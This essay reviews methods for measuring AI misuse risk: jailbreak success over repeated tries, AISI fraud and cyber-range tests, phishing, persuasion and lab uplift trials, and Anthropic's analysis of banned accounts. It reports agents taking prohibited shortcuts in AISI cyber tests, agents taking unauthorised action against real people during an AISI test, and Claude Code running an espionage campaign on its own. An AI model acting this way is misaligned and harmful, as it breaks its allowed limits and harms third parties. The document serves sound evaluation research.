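Readers often lack the details they would need to spot such problems. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published AI test results of all kinds. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model and measurement lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so very few scores have been checked by anyone else.

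### One try and fifty tries

If each attempt at an attack succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A study that measures success per attempt could therefore report 2%, while one that allows 50 attempts could report 64% for the same attack on the same model.

The calculation is reliable only if the tries are independent. If the 2% is an average over 100 requests, the model may always answer two of them and never answer the other 98. Fifty tries at each request would then still give 2%. If it answers half of the requests 4% of the time and the rest never, 50 tries give about 44%. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose when the successes were spread over more requests. Testers therefore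 have to measure the rate for repeated tries, because they cannot reliably calculate it from the rate for one.

More tries also create more chances for the judge to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2, an older model, 100 times. Every request succeeded at least once when the judge only checked for refusals. The figure was 50% with a language model as the judge, and about 42% in the researchers' own informal reading. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses has about a 63% chance of passing at least one in 100 failed responses.

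The relevant rate depends on the attacker, since a beginner may not recognise the one good answer in 50. A company may also ban the account long before the fiftieth try.

The same questions apply to figures that developers publish about their own models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement if both models took the same tests. But if each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer, 20 tries would produce at least one answer 83% of the time. The figure also measures only refusals, so it doesn't account for how useful the answers were or for OpenAI's monitoring of users.

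### Fraud in twelve questions

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) tried to measure usefulness more directly in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They chose romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft, and divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up. They wrote a question and a follow-up for each stage, so a full conversation had 12 requests. One version stated the criminal purpose openly, and the other gave an innocent-sounding reason.

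Law-enforcement specialists and policy officials took part in workshops throughout the design. They checked the stages against their experience, confirmed that the scenarios were priorities, and suggested changes to make the requests more like real criminals' requests. They also helped write the scoring scale and scored some of the responses. Their involvement makes the requests more credible, although they could only draw on crimes known to the authorities.

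The "actionability" scale ran from one (a refusal) to six (a tool that could carry out a task with minimal human direction). Generic information scored two, and material ready for immediate use scored four. A separate six-point scale compared the information in each answer with what the experts believed a web search would find.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the scoring. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with human experts on actionability was 0.72, compared with 0.85 between the experts. On information, its agreement with the experts was 0.79, about the same as the 0.76 between them. The paper's list of limitations contradicts these figures by describing the agreement on information as the weaker of the two.

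The researchers tested 14 models in 20,088 combinations of request and settings, each run five times. On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored one or two and only 5.6% scored four or more. Information scores were somewhat higher, with 67.5% at one or two and 7.5% at four or more. Giving an innocent-sounding reason for the request raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information. The attacker's apparent technical skill made very little difference.

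Safeguards mattered much more. Two of the models had been modified to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their responses scored four or more on actionability. One of these two, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, was the most helpful model by this measure, though it is small by current standards.

The researchers concluded that the models gave relatively little uplift unless users made a serious effort to get round their safeguards. That is a fair summary of the tests, but the overall percentages depend on the mix of models. Anthropic's models made up more than half of the configurations, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest predicted actionability when the requests sounded innocent. A determined fraudster can choose the most helpful model available, so the 22.5% is probably a better guide to what they could get.

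The margin of error could also make the result look more precise than it is. The researchers put the 88.5% between 88.3% and 88.7%, but this range covers only variation within their tests. Results might be very different for other frauds, or for cloned voices and faked pictures, which the study left out. The requests were also fixed in advance, whereas a real fraudster would adapt each question to the previous answer. The researchers acknowledge that they used only low-effort methods and did not measure how the results compare with those of people using a search engine.

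An answer can score high without being useful to a criminal. One response about fake dating profiles scored four for actionability even though it told the user to be "authentic and honest" and not to invent a persona. Scores overstate the threat when a judge accepts material that would fail in practice, and only trials with people can show how often that happens.

### The UK's simulated networks

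AISI has also tested whether agents can carry out cyberattacks, and the results changed quickly in 2026. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's latest results, from 1 December, are in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

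| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

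(GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, but an infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).)

The rates are imprecise because there were so few runs. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six does not by itself prove that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. Even 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. But chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models.

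Zero Energy is a much harder target than The Last Ones. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not plant a route for attackers to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The agents had to gain administrative control of the research systems without being told how. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) is therefore far shorter than a typical run.

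An easier test can hide most of the difference between models, because a benchmark can't show which models are more capable once most of them score near 100%. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its own simulated network attacks.

Scores from the same organisation can also be hard to compare. In April, AISI reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a later comparison that put Mythos Preview at 68.6% and GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. GPT-5.5 leads in that comparison, but it would appear to trail if its score were compared with Mythos Preview's April figure.

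### What the simulated networks lack

AISI's April ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy added automated protection on individual computers but still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Some built-in Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Zorz also reports that a network configuration error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

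All of these differences made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder. Zero Energy is a small network with no cloud services, no real employees for an intruder to deceive and no forgotten old equipment to exploit. The success rate on a real network would therefore not necessarily be lower, although a well-defended one would probably be much harder to attack.

One experiment suggests that active defence can greatly limit AI attackers. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. Attackers that had captured every target on two networks, of six and 30 machines, captured none against the most effective defence. On a simulated company network, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%.

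These figures warrant some caution. Most of the researchers worked for Alias Robotics, which had one of its own models tested as a defender, and others worked for the company that supplied some of the networks. Trials on the networks of six and 30 machines lasted only an hour, so a defender that delayed the attacker past that point would appear to have stopped it. The attackers used models that predate GPT-6 Astra, and nobody has yet published a comparable test of Astra against an active defender.

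Irregular's separate measurement of evasion is another reason not to apply the Zero Energy result to defended networks. Evasion scores barely changed, from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra, whereas the large improvement on Zero Energy came in a test with no security team to evade. Irregular found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the word evidently covers very different levels of protection.

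Some skills carry over to other systems. AISI describes a model that found, for less than £150, a five-step route to other users' data in a shared computing system. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This shows that a model can find such a weakness outside a cyber range, but not how often an outsider could exploit one unnoticed.

### When testers get too little out of a model

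A score can also be too low because the testers failed to draw out what the model can do, a problem known as under-elicitation. They may have given it too little time, poor tools or badly worded instructions, in which case a score of zero shows only that the model failed under those conditions.

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, in its smaller cyber tasks. It says that this limit and its simple software understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI keeps the limit so that results remain comparable over time, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they can manage.

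A limit that suits short tasks can be badly misleading for long ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. *AgentCyberRange*, the academic benchmark in which agents found some unknown flaws, stops every task after two hours and caps the number of steps. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy would have failed under a two-hour limit, although the two benchmarks use different tasks. Zorz notes that better software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve results further, and that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

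Safeguards can also hide a model's ability, because it may refuse a task it could do. AISI therefore turned off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, and warns that the results do not reflect what the models would do in public use. The results are still relevant to misuse because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, and such models eventually catch up with the leading ones. In 2025 tests, AISI found downloadable models 6 to 10 months behind, and it later measured narrower gaps.

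Agents sometimes pass a test without showing the skill it was meant to measure. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one set of AISI's cyber tests tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. If a shortcut exploits a flaw in the test, the score overstates the model's ability. But a shortcut that would also work on a real network is a sign of ability, because a criminal has no reason to follow the intended route.

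More realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives agents access to the open internet and turns off some safety filters to learn what they can do. In July 2026 its security team detected unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test, and AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A closed simulation avoids that danger but cannot show how an agent would use the open internet.

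## Experiments with human participants

Experiments with human participants can test whether people would believe a model's output or manage to use it, which benchmark scores don't show. In some experiments, the participants are potential victims, and researchers record whether they fall for messages written by AI. In others, the participants stand in for attackers, and researchers compare how well they do a task with and without AI.

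### Phishing emails to university volunteers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited around universities with the offer of a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that the researchers were tracking clicks. They learned the study's real purpose afterwards. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

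| Email | Share of the group that clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control group) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the 42-percentage-point gap between the AI emails and the spam. But the spam was a weak baseline, a message from the researchers' own inboxes that they had toned down until email programs accepted it. The comparison with the human experts is a better measure of uplift, and the difference there was zero.

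That estimate of zero difference is imprecise, because with groups of 25 its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28 points in the experts' favour to 28 points in the AI's. The paper's phrase "on par with human experts" therefore means only that the experiment detected no difference between the two. The AI looked up each recipient and wrote an individual message, while the experts wrote one message about a research project for their whole group. Experts who tailored every email might have done better.

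When Heiding and colleagues did the AI's work by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes per target. The AI needed no human time and cost about four cents per email. The researchers estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable with large audiences, but that figure comes from an economic calculation, and nobody in the experiment lost money.

The 2024 study also describes its result as a significant improvement on the previous year's AI. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an experiment with 112 participants, 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, and 69–79% clicked on emails designed with a human method. The AI appeared to have caught up by 2024, but the rate for human-designed emails had also fallen to 54%, which closed about as much of the gap as the AI's rise did. The two experiments used different participants and emails, so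 comparing them cannot show how much the models had improved.

### Older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested emails written by chatbots on 108 older people from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails. Twelve people (11%) clicked on a link (95% confidence interval about 6% to 18%).

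The paper calls these 12 people "compromised", but all they did was click. One of them, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently entered his card details to pay a fake delivery fee in a real scam, but his bank blocked the $200 charge, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). In his case, clicking, disclosing details and losing money were separate steps, and the experiment measured only clicking.

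The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI-written emails fool older people more often than ordinary scam emails do. Carrier Management reports that clients of the security company Proofpoint sent millions of simulated scam emails to their own employees, and 5.8% of them succeeded. The 11% for the older volunteers can't be compared directly with that figure, because it is a share of people, most of whom received more than one email. Counted per email, their rate was 12 out of 268, or 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's.

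The rate may be too high for AI emails in general, because the journalists who worked on the study generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, as a criminal probably would. But it may be too low for real life, because the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days.

Emails written by Meta's chatbot drew eight of the 12 clicks, while the 33 written by ChatGPT drew none. The paper calls Meta's the most successful, but as the Reuters article warns, the results do not measure the chatbots' relative power to deceive. If every email had the same 4.5% chance of a click, 33 emails would draw none about 22% of the time.

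A single email may also be the wrong thing to test. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and answer victims' questions. That kind of fraud depends on a long conversation, which neither phishing experiment tested.

### Political persuasion

Researchers have studied long conversations mainly in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested how far 19 language models could change their minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a percentage-point scale, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion 11.8 points further than the control condition, and GPT-4.5 moved it 10.5 points further. In a follow-up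 to one of the three experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

Experiments of this size can also show that an effect is small. Giving the models personal information about participants added only 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Many people fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter, but a large benefit from doing so is very unlikely under these conditions. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence had a larger effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

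People may not act on an opinion they report on a scale, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

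The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. The paper concludes that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. These correlations are weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because each is calculated from so few points. A correlation of 0.05 across 15 points is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5. It is more telling that, of the eight strategies, supplying information about the issue changed attitudes most but increased signatures least. Signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among people who did not.

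Neither set of experiments measures uplift, because the control groups received no persuasion from humans or AI. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the petition results with other published experiments and found effects similar to, and often larger than, those of door-to-door canvassing and message campaigns. But those experiments differed so much in their causes and participants that the comparison is only rough.

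Both projects paid people to take part, but a propagandist's hardest task may be getting a stranger to talk to a chatbot for seven minutes. Participants in the 2025 experiments did average seven exchanges when they could have stopped after two and still been paid, though they had chosen to take a survey. The 2026 paper accepts that such attention may be difficult to get at scale, and that signing a petition is a small commitment compared with the decisions people worry about most.

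### Trials of would-be attackers

Researchers first tested whether AI helps people do harmful things by assessing written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two best-known early trials, both concerned with biological threats. In a RAND trial published in 2024, 15 teams planned an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts found no significant difference in the plans' viability (p = 0.64), but with so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Its models also dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI's trial of 100 people, also from 2024, found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant.

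A written plan is also weak evidence of whether its author could carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind to test practical work. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a real laboratory. Their tasks stood in for skills that could serve either medicine or a weapons programme. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

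Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Success was 0.79 times as common with AI (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

### When "no significant difference" hides a large effect

The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. It is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. With three more successes, the AI group would have appeared to do 38% better than the other group instead of worse.

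Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and expert forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, but the tasks proved much harder. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about 36% statistical power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. A trial with that power would miss a real effect of this size almost two times in three.

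*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends 95% power for studies of this kind, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. By a standard approximation, 95% power to detect that doubling would have required about 550 people in each group, and few organisations could put 1,100 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks.

Counting partial progress is an easier way to learn more. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Together, the results suggest that AI helped modestly, but they do not rule out that it made no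 difference.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* advises researchers to set in advance the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a fivefold increase, and to test whether the data exclude it, instead of reporting "no significant difference". The data from the Active Site trial exclude a fivefold increase by a wide margin for its own participants, tasks and models, but they cannot exclude a doubling. Whether a doubling is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success would do, which no trial of this kind can measure.

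The ratio that the paper proposes as its main measure is unreliable when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI and one person succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. The paper treats an infinite ratio as a reason for the closest scrutiny, which is sensible, but one success is too little data for a reliable estimate.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a pilot with volunteers, argues the opposite. It says uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than seek statistical power, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions are useful. Active Site's records show, for example, that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one AI model, and that 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. But AI companies use uplift studies to make a yes-or-no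 decision about whether to release a model, and they cannot estimate how often novices would succeed from a description of a few volunteers.

### Larger effects on paper and on screen

AI has made a much larger difference when participants worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people without a background in biology. Ten completed written and multiple-choice tests over two months, and 47 did programming tasks. Gupta and colleagues give the study's main result as a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy.

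Models do well on biology tests and novices can copy their answers, so large gains on computer-based tests are unsurprising. Such gains may be weak evidence of what a person has learned or could do in hands-on work. For this reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing the AI alone as well as people with and without it. If the AI alone does as well as people using it, the people may have added nothing.

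Gupta and colleagues, then mostly at Amazon, ran a newer and larger planning study before a model's release. Non-experts wrote attack plans in four fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The model's instructions were sometimes rated equivalent to an expert's. But the study confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological field, which a trial confined to biology, like most earlier ones, would have missed.

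The study measured the model's effect in two ways. For plans written from scratch, it compared people who had the model with people who did not, which is a fair test. For revised plans, it compared each person's first version, written without the model, with a second version the same person wrote with the model on another day. No group revised its plans without the model, so part of any improvement could have come from the second day's work. As in the early trials, specialists judged from the written plan whether it would succeed, and nobody tried to carry one out.

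### Security testers with an AI agent

Computer security is easier to test realistically, since volunteers can attack a simulated network without endangering anyone. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a trial of penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired participants with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network.

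Experts scored the severity of the weaknesses that each person found and demonstrated. The average score was 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without it, and the person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI (65%) found a weakness on an internal machine, compared with three of the 20 without it (15%). The 95% confidence interval for that difference of 50 percentage points is about 20 to 70, ignoring the pairing. The sample was about a quarter the size of Active Site's, but the effect was so large that chance is very unlikely to explain it.

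Individual scores varied widely, and the highest, 158, belonged to someone who worked without AI. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own. It scored 76, above the average of either group, but never got into the internal network. In this trial, people seem to have helped the agent get further into the network by redirecting it when it was stuck or choosing the next target.

Participants with AI were also more likely to break the rules. Fifteen of the 20 attacked or scanned machines that they had no permission to touch, compared with two of the 20 without AI. That is a serious fault in a professional tester, but it wouldn't matter to a criminal, who works without permission anyway.

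The security trial used later models than Active Site's trial, and its participants knew how to judge an agent's suggestions. Active Site's participants were novices who often could not recognise a wrong answer, and they had to work with their hands. Any of these differences could explain the gap in results, so the two trials do not show that AI helps computer intruders but not biologists. A trial that gave experienced biologists the same AI, or novices the same network, would help to separate the effects of these differences.

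### Volunteers as stand-ins for criminals

Researchers cannot recruit a random sample of criminals, and the students and professionals they can recruit have different motives from attackers and take different risks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies, and recruitment was one of the problems they described. Results from volunteers could understate what attackers would achieve, because a determined attacker may persist for years where a volunteer gives up after eight weeks. They could also overstate it, because Active Site's volunteers had an equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to build.

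The usual defence of these trials is that they need only measure the difference AI makes. If AI helps volunteers and criminals in roughly the same proportion, the ratio of success rates with and without AI can carry over even though the rates themselves do not. That assumption is reasonable for groups with similar skills, but much less so for a novice and a specialist. Skill with AI also matters. An interviewee from an AI company expected complete beginners to gain little from a model, but thought the same people might do well after six months of practice. Active Site gave its participants four hours of training.

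Harmless stand-in tasks raise a similar difficulty, because researchers have to pick one route to a harmful result and replace its dangerous parts. One interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking whether success at a stand-in task predicts success at similar tasks, for example by requiring it to explain at least a quarter of the variation. This is better than relying on intuition, but it could leave three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers also cannot ethically check the stand-in against the harmful task itself.

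Consent also limits realism, though ethics boards allowed both phishing teams to conceal what they were measuring if they explained it afterwards. Employers can go further by sending simulated scams to staff during ordinary work. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 study by Weinz and colleagues that did this in three organisations and included emails written by AI. Such simulations solve much of the problem of wary volunteers, but they still stop once someone clicks, because researchers cannot let victims lose real money.

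### Moving models and missing studies

It is hard to keep AI from the comparison group because it is now built into search engines and office software. Four of Active Site's 76 internet-only participants admitted to occasionally using AI, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants also know whether they are using AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

The model can also change during the study. Active Site's participants received a new OpenAI model on day 28 and a new Anthropic model on day 35. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model began to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. A study that compares people from before and after such a change is testing more than one version of the AI.

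To make studies easier to compare, the interviewees suggested frozen versions of models, shared libraries of tasks, and agreed rules for what the comparison group may use. But results from a frozen version describe a model that companies will soon replace. The models in Active Site's trial, which ended in August 2025, are now several generations old.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift. To keep up with new models, researchers could then forecast each model's uplift and run a human trial only when the forecast was worrying. This would need many comparable trials, and few exist. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees covered subjects from biology to software engineering and had a median of 110 participants. Active Site's results are also discouraging, because the models it tested had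 scored very well on biology benchmarks but gave novices little measurable help.

Three of those 16 studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. If organisations are most reluctant to publish results that show a large uplift in a dangerous field, published trials will tend to understate how much AI can help an attacker.

Even a perfect trial measures only what people can do with a model today, but a company about to release a model also needs to know what people will be able to do after several years of practice with it.

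## AI companies' records of misuse

AI companies can observe real attackers, whereas trials use volunteers to stand in for them. Anyone who misuses a hosted model such as Claude or ChatGPT has to send requests to the company's computers. The company's investigators can then see what the person asked for, how the model answered and, if it was working as an agent, which commands it ran.

AI companies can see how people use their models, but they see much less of what happens afterward. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that it can often watch people plan an influence operation, which is a covert attempt to sway public opinion, but can't see the operation once it goes live. It relies on public reporting and data from other platforms to learn whether anyone read the material.

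It can also be hard to tell who is behind an account. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from paying customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. A person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the researchers included only those with enough detail to classify. They summarized each account's activity, identified the techniques in the summary and matched them to entries in the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time.

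The most common use was preparation. People behind 560 of the accounts (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and about 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network (lateral movement). Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers rely on AI more before a break-in than after it.

That is probably right, but the figures could have other explanations. Anthropic may have closed some accounts before their users got into a network. Other users may have taken the malware Claude wrote and continued with ordinary software, where the company could not see them. The 54 are the accounts Anthropic saw using Claude for lateral movement, and more of the 832 may have done so by other means.

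The study also counts each account as one "actor". If other people rotated accounts as the Bangladeshi operator did, there were fewer than 832 actors, and the most persistent would have been counted several times. Guru and colleagues do not report how often two analysts would classify the same account the same way.

### A risk score made by addition

Guru and colleagues gave every account a score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact instead, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero.

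If someone with clear criminal intent uses Claude to write working malware, but nobody knows of a victim, the three components might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying them gives zero, so the case would be overlooked. Adding them with equal weight gives 57 out of 100, which is much more useful to a company that wants to stop people before they find a victim.

Guru and colleagues describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is. The drawback is that the scores do not predict success. A user with a score of 60 is not twice as likely to break into a network as one with 30, and may never have tried. Guru and colleagues would even give a substantial score to a beginner who accidentally produced a dangerous program while experimenting, which is not misuse under a definition that requires a deliberate act.

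Technical skill was a poor predictor of the score. The researchers removed skill from the total to avoid comparing it partly with itself, then found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Skill therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques an account used was a similarly poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

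Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI has made skill less important. That may be true, but the correlation would look weak for other reasons too. Skill is hard to judge from conversations in which the model does the technical work, and errors in measuring skill weaken the correlation. The most skilled attackers may also be the best at hiding what they want, in which case their scores would be misleadingly low or the study would miss them. Because the score does not measure damage, the result cannot show that unskilled users cause as much damage as skilled ones.

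Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts involving it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. But Guru and colleagues write that their scoring gives the highest weights to activities such as lateral movement, so the scoring itself may account for part of the gap. They took care to avoid this circularity when they examined skill, but describe no similar check for lateral movement.

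### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyberattacks and that they are doing riskier things with it.

The study cannot establish the first of these, because the number of accounts with enough detail to classify is a poor measure of the number of attackers. The second is more plausible. Between the two periods, searches for user accounts on a network became 8.9% more common and tool development became 12% less common, which fits a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

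These changes are small, though, compared with the rise in the share of riskier accounts from 33.5% to 56.1%. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the researchers describe the overall pattern as stable. The cutoff between low and medium risk may exaggerate the change. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average would have to rise by only about 0.6 standard deviations to produce this increase.

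Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise, and in principle it could explain all of it. If the true mix of accounts had stayed the same, the company's chance of catching and documenting a riskier account, relative to a less risky one, would have had to grow to about two and a half times its earlier level. There is no public evidence on whether its detection changed by that much.

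The next comparison may be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic has used the study's findings to update the software that looks for its highest-risk users. To tell better detection from worse behaviour, the company could run its current software on records from the earlier period, if it has kept enough of them.

### The espionage campaign of November 2025

One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. In November 2025, Anthropic reported the group's activity as a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign. According to Guru and colleagues, the group compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to freely available security-testing software. The agent then ran the commands itself, from the first survey of a target to the theft of data, and decided what to collect.

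The group was unremarkable by conventional measures. It used 30 techniques, fewer than some accounts with low scores. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to orchestration. ATT&CK then had no category for orchestration, for an AI system's decisions to change course during an attack, or for execution without human intervention.

All 13,873 observations are ATT&CK techniques, and the catalogue has no entry for orchestration, so the published counts do not show how many of the other accounts used it or how those accounts scored. This weakens the claim that orchestration sets the most dangerous attackers apart, which depends heavily on GTG-1002. To test it properly, the researchers would need to code every account for orchestration and compare the scores, preferably using a scoring method in which orchestration does not itself raise the score.

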